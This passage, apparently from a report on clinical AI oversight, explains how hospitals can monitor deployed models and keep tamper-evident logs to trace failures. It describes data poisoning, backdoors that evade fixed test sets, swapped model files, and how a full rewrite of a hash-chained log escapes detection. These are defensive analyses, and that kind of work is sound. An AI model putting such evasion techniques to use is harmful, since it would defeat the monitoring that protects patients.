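Monitoring can show that a model's inputs, outputs or results have changed, and sometimes when. Staff can then compare versions and sites to narrow down where the change came from. Many hospitals would have little monitoring in place to start with. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

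### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | Example | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no lactate result | Within minutes, though a reliable comparison may need hundreds of patients |
| Outputs | Number of sepsis alarms a week | Within minutes, with the same need for numbers |
| Clinician overrides | Nurses dismissing alarms | Within hours |
| Outcomes | Confirmed sepsis, or death | After days, months or years |
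| Security events | A login from an unknown computer | Within seconds if a detection rule matches, but possibly never if the activity looks routine |

These times are rough expectations of when a signal will exist, which may be well before anybody looks at it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams review alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT tickets and near-miss reports every week or month, and again after an incident or update. On a monthly schedule, a change visible on the first day could go unreviewed for four weeks.

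Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a model works, but Guan and Bates note that hospitals often get them late or not at all. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome instead. For example, a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. That shortens the wait, but treatment prompted by the model can still change the outcome. Feng and colleagues say the best statistical remedy is to withhold predictions for a random subset of patients, which is ethically difficult.

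Overrides arrive sooner but are hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored images at two British hospital trusts. Staff accepted or rejected the programs' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site and rose at the other, which the researchers took as a possible sign of growing automation bias. The software had not changed, so a better model does not explain the rise, but staff may have been getting used to the tool. Some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

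If the AI reports X-rays without a radiologist, there are no overrides to count. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals then lose their usual audits of disagreement, and suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images the AI has called normal.

A model's inputs can also change while its performance stays about the same. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's average AUROC hardly changed. A test that compared new images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the change in the data, though with a delay. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check the model, which may still be working well.

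### Control charts

Every measurement varies a little from week to week. Feng and colleagues distinguish this common-cause variation, which is expected, from special-cause variation, which means something in the system has changed. A control chart helps separate the two. The hospital measures the normal average and spread, then sets limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. It plots each new measurement and investigates when one falls outside the limits.

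Suppose the sepsis software normally raises an average of 50 alarms a week, with a standard deviation of 5, and a fault lowers the average to 45. The simplest kind of chart, the Shewhart chart, tests each week's count separately. With limits three standard deviations from the normal average, at 35 and 65, only about one week in 44 after the fault would have a count low enough to be flagged.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the shortfalls:

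C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + 50 − x_t − 2.5)

Here x_t is the number of sepsis alarms in week t, C_t is the running total and 2.5 is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. With 45 alarms a week, the total grows by about 2.5 each week and reaches a limit of 20 in about eight weeks. A third type, the exponentially weighted moving average chart, also uses past weeks but gives recent ones more weight.

A change in the patients can set off these charts even if the software is working properly. Luis and colleagues therefore compared each X-ray result with the result expected for a patient of that age and sex. For example, if a finding has an expected probability of 10% and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive result adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. They chose limits that stable software would cross in about 5% of simulated runs.

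Hospitals can chart a model's inputs separately from the relation between inputs and outcomes. This helps investigators tell covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts blood pressure, with one new patient at each time point. At point 30, they changed the average starting blood pressure slightly and the relation between inputs and outcome more strongly. The alarm came at point 35, though the delay would differ for a change of another size. The separate charts are less useful for judging intent, because poisoning and careless labelling can both look like concept drift.

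### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares all the values in two groups, so it can find changes that leave the average alone. To test whether lactate results have changed, a hospital would follow these steps:

1. Collect the results of a reference group and of recent patients.
2. For each possible lactate value, calculate the share of each group at or below it.
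3. Find the largest gap between the two shares, called D.
4. Compare D with the gap that chance would rarely produce.

In symbols, D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|, where F is the share of a group at or below the value x. If the reference group is much larger than the group of n recent patients, D exceeds roughly 1.36/√n by chance alone in 5% of tests. Suppose 70% of the reference group but only 55% of 100 recent patients have a lactate of 2 or less, and this is the widest gap. D is then 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.136, so the test flags a change.

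If a hospital tests 34 independent features this way, with a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^34, or about 83%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.15% for each feature and keeps the overall chance at 5% or less. The limit for D rises to about 1.90/√n. For 100 patients that is 0.19, and the change in lactate falls below it. For 500 patients the limit is 0.085, and the same change would be well above it, so the hospital has to wait for more patients to detect a change of this size.

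The test checks one feature at a time, so it can miss serious errors. If a bug or an intruder shuffled the lactate results among patients, every patient might have the wrong result, but the group would have the same values as before and D would be zero.

### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS, a system for supervising model updates, on sepsis prediction and on outlining brain tumours in scans. AEGIS includes the corrected KS test. Its drift score is the share of monitored features that have changed significantly. The sepsis version monitored 34 features, so a score of 0.412 means 14 had changed.

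After each retraining, AEGIS tests the new model on a fixed set of patients whom it never uses for training. In the sepsis experiment, the main rules were as follows, in order of priority:

- **Reject** the model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
- Send it for **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
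- Give **conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- **Approve** it otherwise.

AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the model already in use if that model performs too badly on the newest batch of patients, if it does much worse on them than on the fixed set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. It can therefore approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one in the same round.

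In iteration 8 of the sepsis experiment, the researchers distorted all 34 features in a batch of 100 patients, and the released model failed on that batch. The new model had learned from the same 100 records, but they made up less than 0.5% of its training data. It reached a sensitivity of 0.697 on the fixed set, and AEGIS approved it.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that danger to the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That follows only if the new model copes better with distorted data, which the fixed set could not test because it contained none. Approving iteration 8 is also hard to reconcile with the rules. Iteration 7 had gone to clinical review because its sensitivity, 0.702, was 0.021 below the reference, and iteration 8 was 0.026 below it. The paper attributes the different treatment to the alarm, which apparently suspends the comparison with the reference. If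 so, the alarm made approval easier, and the decision was less independent of the alarm than the paper says.

In iteration 10 the new model failed too. The researchers added noise to every feature in a batch of 25,000 patients and reversed the labels of 80% of those with sepsis and 30% of those without. The new model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, so AEGIS rejected it, and the alarm went off because the released model had also failed on the batch. The new model's AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.919 in the previous round, and its specificity was 0.999. It still ranked patients well but flagged far too few of them. This case supports the advice of Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, that hospitals track ranking, calibration and performance at the alarm threshold together.

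In this experiment every batch joined the training pool, even when the retrained model was rejected, so corrupted records made up 51% of the pool after iteration 10. A hospital that worked this way would have to find and remove the corrupted records before retraining again.

AEGIS would have given the same rejection and alarm if a faulty conversion program had scrambled the records in the same way. Its rules use patient data, labels and performance figures, none of which shows who changed what. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it for natural drift, not attacks. They add that poisoning could harm one group of patients while overall performance stays the same, in which case AEGIS might not raise an alarm.

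### Detecting real differences between hospitals

The researchers built iterations 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so those iterations mostly confirm that the rules work as programmed. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. At each batch size, the researchers compared a reference group from Hospital A with 100 other batches from Hospital A and 100 batches from Hospital B.

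| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Hospital B batches with a drift score of at least 0.30 | Average drift score for Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.153 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.266 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.396 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.538 |

No batch from Hospital A reached 0.30, although Afdideh and colleagues caution that this does not prove the false alarm rate is zero. With 100 patients, the scores already separated the two hospitals perfectly, but they were too low to trigger a response. A lower threshold would have worked for small batches.

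The average score rises down the table although the hospitals stay the same, because a larger batch makes smaller differences statistically significant. So a score of 0.30 means something different in a small hospital than in a large one. Under the sepsis rules as written, a score of 0.50 leads to extra monitoring, but a score of 0.80 leads to neither extra monitoring nor a drift alarm. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to stop the system from switching back and forth between responses.

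AEGIS describes all its thresholds as illustrative and says that real ones would need a formal risk analysis. Its drift score cannot detect concept drift. A fall in the released model's performance on new patients may be a sign of it, but measuring that fall requires correct labels, which AEGIS assumes experts have supplied.

### How long detection can take

Suppose the hospital with the sepsis software admits 40 intensive-care patients a week. This number is an assumption, but it shows how slowly evidence can build up. If a test needs 500 patients, as AEGIS did for reliable detection at its 0.30 threshold, the delay is

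500 patients ÷ 40 patients a week = 12.5 weeks

A hospital that retrains every month would release two or three more versions in that time. If the change came halfway through a batch and the mixed batch passed, the delay would be nearly 19 weeks. Checking every month would not help much, because the hospital would have only about 170 new patients each time, and AEGIS flagged only 11% of batches of 200. If a lower threshold worked for batches of 100, the hospital would need two and a half weeks to collect enough patients.

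Waiting for outcomes takes longer. In the first AEGIS training set, 8.8% of patients had sepsis. At that rate, the hospital would see about 3.5 patients with sepsis a week. It would need about 132 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.62, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That would take nearly 38 weeks, during which the software would miss about 13 more patients with sepsis than it would have at 0.72.

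Images may need even larger samples. When Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the share of male patients, their test never found a significant change with 500 X-rays. With 4,000, it found one once the rise reached 40%. They note that a large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a smaller one might need months. The type of change also matters. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%.

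The faster test, the KS test on inputs, would also miss most of the possible causes of the June failure. It could detect a changed laboratory code, but not wrong labels or a replaced model file, because these don't alter the inputs.

### Checks that narrow the cause

A hospital can avoid some of this waiting by preparing comparisons in advance. The table gives the results to expect from each of the four possible causes acting alone, assuming each hospital retrains its own copy of the software.

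| Cause | June version on a fixed test set | May version on current patients | Other hospitals | Security alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed laboratory code | Normal | Also misses patients | Affected if they use the same laboratory | None expected |
| Batch mislabelled by a clerk | Worse | Better than June | Unaffected | None expected |
| Records falsified by an employee | Worse | Better than June | Unaffected | Perhaps none, since the employee has authorised access |
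| Replaced model file | Worse | Better than June | Unaffected unless the intruder reached them too | Possibly one for the changed file |

**A fixed test set** helps staff tell a change in the model from a change in its surroundings. They can run it on the day of an update, without waiting for new patients. If the new version does as well as the old one, a problem in practice is more likely to come from a change in the laboratory, the patients or the way staff use the software. A model with a backdoor can still pass if the test set lacks the input that triggers it.

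The test set can also make useful learning look like failure. In the brain-tumour experiment, AEGIS scored the overlap between the model's outline of a tumour and an expert's from 0 to 1. The fixed test set contained only scans taken after treatment. When the researchers began adding scans taken before surgery to the training data, the score on new batches rose as high as 0.931, but the score on the fixed set fell from 0.742 to 0.698, and AEGIS rejected five versions in a row. Those rejections make sense if the model must still work on scans taken after treatment, but they would not by themselves be a sign of bad data.

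**A frozen earlier version** running in parallel on current patients distinguishes a bad update from bad inputs. If the frozen May version and the live June version both start missing patients, the June update is unlikely to be the only cause. If only the June version does, the update or its file is the likely source. As in a silent trial, staff should not see the frozen version's predictions. The frozen version will go out of date, so a gap between the two that widens slowly over a year may only mean that retraining has helped the live version. A sudden gap on the day of an update is better evidence of a problem.

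**Comparison between sites** separates local causes from shared ones, much as it does during a staged release. Investigators should not compare the sites' data directly, however. In the two-hospital test, Hospital B's patients differed enough from Hospital A's to set off the drift threshold even though nothing was wrong at either hospital. It is safer to compare each hospital with its own past and then check which hospitals changed at the same time.

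**Matching clinical alarms with security alerts** is the only one of these checks that tests for an intruder. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording a model's inputs, outputs, system states and errors on synchronised clocks, which would make such matching possible.

A security alert shortly before a clinical alarm is weak evidence of a breach if security alerts are common. With two alerts a week at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the three days before a clinical alarm is about 58%. If investigators count only alerts about the server that stores the model, and these average one every three months, the chance falls to about 3%. A match with one of these rarer alerts deserves attention, although attacks may be so rare that most such matches are still coincidences.

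None of the four checks reliably separates the clerk's mistake from the employee's falsification.

### Disagreement between several models

A hospital could also run several different models on the same patients and investigate when they disagree. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a version of this for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Several other models examine the same scan, and the radiologist places more or less confidence in the result depending on how much the models agree. The study used this method to find doubtful results and did not test security.

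Abtahi proposes using disagreement between models to detect poisoning. The hospital would first measure how often they normally disagree, then look for sudden increases, especially in one group of patients or around one type of decision. If models of different designs agree but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from all the rest, that model may have been compromised. Afdideh and colleagues suggest adding to AEGIS a similar comparison between old and new versions.

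Both patterns have other explanations. One supplier's model might disagree with the others because of an ordinary bug, or because it is the only one that recognises a new disease. Models of different designs might agree because the hospital retrained them all on the same poisoned records.

Small attacks could also be hard to see. Suppose two models normally disagree on about 40 of every 1,000 scans (4%), and a backdoor causes five more disagreements. The total would be 45, well within ordinary variation. If all five were among 50 patients from one group, that group would have about seven disagreements instead of two, which would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time. But a hospital that checked 20 groups and applied the Bonferroni correction would flag a group only if that probability were below 0.25%, so it would still miss this one.

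Abtahi's paper sets out a configuration for each of its eight attack scenarios and labels them all theoretical and unvalidated. It leaves open how many alerts staff would have to review, how many of those would be false, and what it would cost to run the extra models.

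## What must be logged to reconstruct the cause?

Monitoring can show that the sepsis software got worse in June. To explain one patient's death, investigators also need records of what happened at each step, made at the time and protected from later changes. A hospital has to start keeping most of these records before anything goes wrong, because it can't recreate them afterwards.

### Seven kinds of record

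| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The input as the model received it | Whether the model had the right data when it calculated the score |
| The output, including scores that set off no alarm | Whether the software narrowly missed the patient, missed her by a wide margin or never scored her |
| Model and configuration version | Which model file, alarm threshold and other settings were in use |
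| Source and author of each training record | Where a wrong label came from and which account last changed it |
| Approval of each update | Who accepted the new version, and on the basis of which tests |
| Access events | Which accounts opened or changed the model, its data or its settings |
| What the clinician did | Whether staff saw the output, and what they did next |

The first record differs from the patient's chart, which may include results that arrived after the software calculated the score. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI agents that help coordinate care, takes a digital fingerprint of the available information before the agent proposes an action, so that nobody can claim the agent had a result that arrived afterwards.

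*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical model. Each entry has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. These records can also show how staff respond to a model, and in one case they showed a rise in laboratory testing after alerts that intensive-care patients were deteriorating. But the format describes a model in use, so a hospital would probably need separate logs of who labelled the training data and who approved each update.

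Clinicians' actions are the hardest part to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is supposed to check the AI and what they should do. The software can record that a nurse dismissed an alarm, but if no alarm sounds, it can record at most whether anyone opened the page with the patient's score.

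### How a hash-chained log works

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. To make edits detectable, engineers use a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file or a piece of text. The same content always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. It would take impractically long to work out the content from the code or to find other content with the same code. A common method, SHA-256, produces codes usually written as 64 characters.

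A hash can identify a model file, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. It can also link the entries of a log. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content, its position and the hash of the entry before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), n, e_n)

Here e_n is the content of entry n, h_n is its hash and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. The next table shows three chained entries from the sepsis example, with invented codes shortened to four characters.

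| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June, 02:00. The update server installs the June model file, whose fingerprint is 81c4. | START | a3f1 |
| 2 | 14 June, 03:10. Model 81c4 gives the patient a score of 0.31. The threshold is 0.50, so no alarm sounds. | a3f1 | 7be0 |
| 3 | 14 June, 06:40. A doctor orders antibiotics for the patient. | 7be0 | d92c |

Suppose someone wants to blame the nurse, and changes entry 2 to say that the score was 0.71 and an alarm sounded. To hide the change, this person has to go through several steps:

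1. If they change only the text, a checker that recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 15ea. The stored hash is 7be0, so the change is visible.
2. If they also replace the stored hash with 15ea, entry 2 passes the check. But entry 3 still gives 7be0 as the previous hash, so the link between the two entries is broken.
3. If they put 15ea into entry 3 as well, they have to recalculate that entry's own hash, which becomes 40b7. All three entries now pass.

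The chain therefore exposes a careless edit but not a complete rewrite of the log. The checker in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) replays the chain from the start and reports the first entry that does not match. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar design for data-processing records, uses the same kind of check to find inserted, deleted or moved entries. A mismatch shows where the log changed but not what the entry contained before, so the hospital also needs a backup copy.

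### Outside copies and signatures

To detect a complete rewrite of the log, the hospital has to keep the latest hash somewhere the person rewriting it cannot reach. If an outside organisation holds the original hash, d92c, the hospital can compare it with the rewritten chain's hash, 40b7, and see that the log has changed. The organisation learns nothing about the patient from the hash.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI-assisted genome engineering, explains why the outside copy should also include the number of entries. If somebody deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, and a checker cannot tell that the log was ever longer. The design can also mix a secret key into the hashes, so that someone who can write to the log but lacks the key cannot rewrite it undetected. An administrator with both the key and write access still can. *BioFirewall*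 provides a way to send the latest hash outside but does not run an outside store, so in its current form it cannot detect a rewrite by such an administrator.

A copy of the log's latest hash stored outside the hospital protects only the entries made before the copy. If the hospital sends the hash every midnight, an administrator can rewrite that day's entries undetected until the next midnight. Sending it more often shortens this period and adds little data, since a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes.

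Digital signatures add information about who made an entry. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the manager who approves an update signs its fingerprint, nobody can later attach the approval to another file. But the signature only identifies a key, so someone who steals the manager's key can produce a valid approval.

### Version attestation

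The model version in a log may be wrong, for example if an intruder replaced the model file without changing its version number. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators need version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact system that produced it. By their definition, the link should cover the model version, the configuration, any documents the system retrieved and the conditions in which it was running.

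For the sepsis alert, a separate protected component could calculate the hash of each model file when the software loads it. Each time the model scores a patient, the component would sign a statement containing that hash, the hashes of the settings and the input, the score and the time. The component has to be separate because altered software could report a false version number.

The hospital also has to archive the model files so that investigators can run the version that scored the patient as well as identify it. Archiving is harder for an implant that adjusts itself every day. One option is to save the original model and an ordered list of every adjustment, but engineers could rebuild the model as it was on a given date only if repeating the adjustments gave the same result.

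Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe version attestation as a missing capability. Without it, an outside investigator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm if the company updated its model between the injury and the investigation.

### Who can reach the evidence?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's broader argument is that what an investigator can conclude depends mainly on what they can reach. Their paper is a position paper, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated its procedure on a body of real investigations. They distinguish three levels of access:

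- With white-box access, the investigator has the model itself, its training data and the process that produced it. The maker usually has this.
- With grey-box access, the investigator has the logs, settings and other records of the system in use, but not the model or its training data. A hospital that buys a finished product is usually in this position.
- With black-box access, the investigator has only the inputs and outputs. An outside regulator often starts here, and a patient's family may have less still.

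The paper illustrates the levels with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm uses its logs to show that one suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show only that the harmful pattern exists, and by then the developer has updated the model. The confidence ratings are part of the invented case and were not measured.

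The maker can use software to estimate which training examples most influenced an output, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such estimates are often approximate in large models and do not prove a cause. They also say that investigators should always consider that the model may have worked as built and caused harm without any attack.

The paper also ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, adapting a principle from ordinary computer forensics. Investigators should first collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would be more useful.

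| Evidence, from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived | Can investigators recover it? |
|---|---|
| Processor memory during the calculation | Rarely, and only if engineers had prepared for it |
| The complete input given to the model | Only if something saved it at the time |
| Messages passing between systems | Only if someone was recording the network |
| The server's working memory | In principle, but few tools can interpret it |
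| Logs of requests and outputs | Usually, if logging was switched on |
| Documents that the system retrieves | Yes, but they may have changed since |
| Records of an AI agent's actions, and its stored memory | Only if the software keeps them |
| Model files | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| Training data and their history | Usually only for the developer |

The paper's most useful observation is that the party first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. Short-lived evidence is lost unless someone has prepared to capture it, and the maker usually holds the training data and the model. Erin Ralph was in roughly this position in 2024, when a Texas appeals court blocked her attempt to question the supplier of the TruDi surgical system.

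The ranking fits locked models better than adaptive ones. It places model files and training data last because they are relatively stable, but in the sepsis example both could change before the logs expire. A hospital that retrains its own software does hold the training data, evidence the maker would otherwise have, but the family still depends on the hospital to share it.

### Reconstructing the sepsis case

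Suppose the hospital whose sepsis software began missing patients in June kept all seven kinds of record and stored the latest hash externally. In August, investigators copy the logs and archived files, record the hashes of the copies and note everyone who handles them. They then check the four possible causes against the evidence.

On 1 June, a manager approved a model file with the fingerprint 81c4. If the attestation for the patient's score gives 5d0e instead, the software was running a different file. An attack could explain the mismatch, but so could a damaged copy or an engineer's unapproved repair. The access log may help investigators tell these apart. Suppose it shows that a maintenance contractor's account replaced the file from an outside address at 23:40 on 1 June. If there was no work order and the contractor was on a flight at the time, somebody else used the account, and a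 breach is very likely. Investigators can run both files on the recorded input to find out whether the approved version would have raised the alarm.

**The laboratory code.** If the fingerprints match, investigators check the input next. The log for 14 June shows that the software received no lactate result it recognised and used a normal value of 1.0 instead. The laboratory's system shows that the laboratory sent a result of 4.1 under a new code. Earlier log entries show that the first such substitution happened at 06:12 on 1 June, four hours after the update. The new model read lactate results correctly during those four hours. The exact times therefore separate two changes that monitoring would have placed on the same day. When investigators rerun the June model with a lactate of 4.1, the score rises from 0.31 to 0.63, above the alarm threshold. The laboratory's change record may also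 contain an approved request for the new code, which would point to an ordinary fault.

If the file and the input were both correct, investigators next check the data used for the retraining. The hospital saved a copy on 1 June, and its hash matches the one in the log. Comparing the copy with the original charts shows that 140 patients with sepsis are labelled "no sepsis". The editing history shows that one account changed all 140 labels between 20 and 29 May. When engineers correct the labels and retrain with the same settings and random starting values, the new model gives the patient a score of 0.58, so the wrong labels explain the missed alarm.

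The logs do not show why the labels were wrong. A clerk who misread a coding rule and an employee who falsified the records would both have used their own passwords to change records they were allowed to edit. The manager would have approved the update either way, and every hash and signature would be valid.

Investigators can check whether the edits fit a pattern that an honest mistake would produce. Suppose the clerk believed that sepsis required a positive blood culture, a test that grows bacteria from the patient's blood. All 140 patients should then have negative cultures, and the clerk should have relabelled every patient with a negative culture. If the edits fit this rule exactly, an honest mistake becomes more likely, but an insider who knew about the common misreading could have followed it as cover. If the edits skip some of these patients, that is suspicious, although the clerk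 may have learned the rule halfway through. Requiring a written reason for each edit would help only a little, since a dishonest employee could give a false one.

Logs are better at exposing an outsider than an insider. Evidence of how an outsider got into the system can be enough to establish a breach, because outsiders have no permission to be there. If an insider with permission made a harmful edit, investigators would have to show that it was deliberate. A good log can show how the error reached the patient, but not what anyone intended. Messages, payments and interviews may help show intent, but they are not part of the audit log.

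### Objections to detailed logging

Detailed logs put patients' privacy at risk, because a log that lets an investigator recalculate a patient's score contains a copy of part of her medical record, which somebody could steal. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, offers a partial solution. It encrypts the sensitive details and builds the chain from hashes of the content. After a set period, the system erases the encrypted details but keeps the entries and records the erasure in the chain. A checker can still verify that nobody has altered the log.

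After the erasure, the hospital could still prove that its software had scored the patient on 14 June, but could no longer rerun the score for a later investigation. Hashing alone also doesn't hide a simple value, because anyone could hash the few hundred plausible lactate results and look for a match. The software should therefore add a secret random number to each value before hashing it. The length of an entry can also hint at its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that unusually large records may indicate scans or long clinical notes, and proposes evidence records with a fixed number of fixed-length fields.

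A second objection is the amount of storage required, which should be small for a sepsis alert. If the software scores 300 patients every hour and each entry takes up 2 kilobytes, the log grows by about 14 megabytes a day, or 5 gigabytes a year. Scans are much larger, but the hospital already archives them, so the log only has to include each scan's location and hash. Storage is a bigger problem for systems that process continuous signals and for implants with little memory.

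MedLog limits storage by sampling records according to risk, keeping some records for less time and delaying writing to permanent storage. Sampling could be a mistake for a sepsis alert, because investigators of missed cases most need the low scores that seem least worth keeping. If a hospital kept every high score but only one in ten low ones, it would have a 90% chance of losing the score of a patient whom the software had wrongly rated as safe.

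The logging system may be compromised. A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, so an intruder who controls the software can still write false entries or switch off the log. The hospital can send each entry to a separate computer immediately and add a routine entry every minute so that gaps are easy to see. A crashed server would also leave a gap, so a gap alone would not show whether there was a breach.

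A log can also preserve false data. The FDA notes in its current cybersecurity guidance that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not their validity. If a loose sensor or an attacker raises a glucose reading before it reaches the log, the checks will still pass, even though the number is wrong. To detect the error, investigators need either another copy of the reading that differs or an independent measurement, such as a laboratory blood test.

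The last difficulty is that some systems can give different outputs for the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list many possible reasons, including random choices inside the model, changes in the documents it retrieves and updates by the supplier. If the log contains the output, investigators can read what the system told a clinician, but they need to rerun the system to find out what it would have done under other conditions.

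If a system's output varies between runs on the same input, investigators can run each version many times and compare the results. Suppose a generative system omitted a drug warning and a patient was harmed as a result. If the updated version omits the warning in 600 of 1,000 runs and the previous version in 30 of 1,000, the update greatly increased the risk. If both versions omit it in about 600, the update probably made no difference. Neither result shows for certain what the previous version would have produced on that occasion, so the report should give a probability.

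### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging but leaves most of the details open. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the maker and the user. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, most medical devices with AI remain high-risk after this year's amendments, apart from a narrow group that makers may certify themselves. The logging duty applies to medical devices from August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

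Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a medical device maker has to decide which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets the article as a reason to log each use of a model, give every dataset a unique identifier and record each training run so that engineers can reconstruct it. Those records would be very useful in the sepsis case, but the paper's interpretation is only one reading of a general duty. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act points towards version attestation without defining it.

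Article 19 covers how long automatically generated logs are kept, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the minimum as six months, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, which could justify keeping logs for longer. *Article 26* limits deployers' duty to logs "under their control", so a hospital may have little to keep if the software sends its logs straight to the maker.

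Logs kept for six months would still exist when the family asked its question in August, but not in many slower cases. Abtahi estimates that data poisoning could go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and Ralph was still seeking evidence from TruDi's supplier two years after her operation. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might meet the minimum but have no logs left to show an investigator.

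In the United States, the main rule on audit records comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The official 2019 text on govinfo requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, from the continuously updated edition of the regulations, applies the section to "a covered entity or business associate", which includes most hospitals and many of the companies that handle data for them. ASHA's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards* notes that the audit rule has no implementation specifications. The rule would cover the records system in which the clerk or the employee changed the labels, but it does not require the log to contain the old value, the new value or the model version that later learned from the changed label.

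The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, issued in February 2026, is more detailed but formally nonbinding. It recommends that devices detect and log suspected security breaches, and that makers provide a way to store the logs securely off the device. Its examples of events to log include login attempts, changes to settings and unusual network traffic. It also recommends that devices refuse updates that fail a cryptographic check, and that the version number itself be signed or similarly protected. The FDA advises against returning to an earlier version unless safety makes it absolutely necessary, because older software may be easier to attack. Devices should log any rollback.

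The FDA also recommends that makers preserve the complete software environment in which they built and tested a device, so that they can safely prepare later updates. This would help investigators too, because engineers could use that environment to run an old version after an injury.

Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, say that makers must in practice follow such guidance to get a device authorised. But the guidance is about security, and none of its example events would capture an employee with valid access changing a training label. Jung and Son also find that American, European and Korean regulators tend to handle injuries and security weaknesses through separate processes. The access log may therefore be with the security team while the report of the patient's death is with the patient-safety office,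 and investigators need to obtain both records to connect them.

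## What do hospitals and makers owe when the cause is unknown?

A hospital that suspects its software has harmed patients must protect patients, save the evidence and report to several authorities, in some cases within a day, before anyone knows whether the cause was a fault or a breach. If the cause is never found, a court may still have to decide whether a harmed patient or their family receives compensation.

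### Four ways to respond

Suppose that in late June the hospital notices that its sepsis software has been missing patients since the update. The hospital can isolate the software from the network, roll it back to the May version, have staff review its results more closely, or keep using it as before.

| Response | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is a breach | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
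| Isolation | Stops faulty data or updates from arriving, but patients lose the alarms if the software needs live data | Shuts out an outside intruder, with the same loss of alarms. An insider may still have access | Protects stored files, but staff who also switch off the server lose what is in its memory |
| Rollback | Helps if the update was bad, but not if the laboratory or a sensor is the source | Removes an altered model, but leaves stolen passwords and other changes in place | May overwrite the suspect version |
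| Closer human review | Catches some of the errors and takes up staff time | Also catches some errors, but the intruder can still change things | Leaves the system as it is and adds a record of what staff saw |
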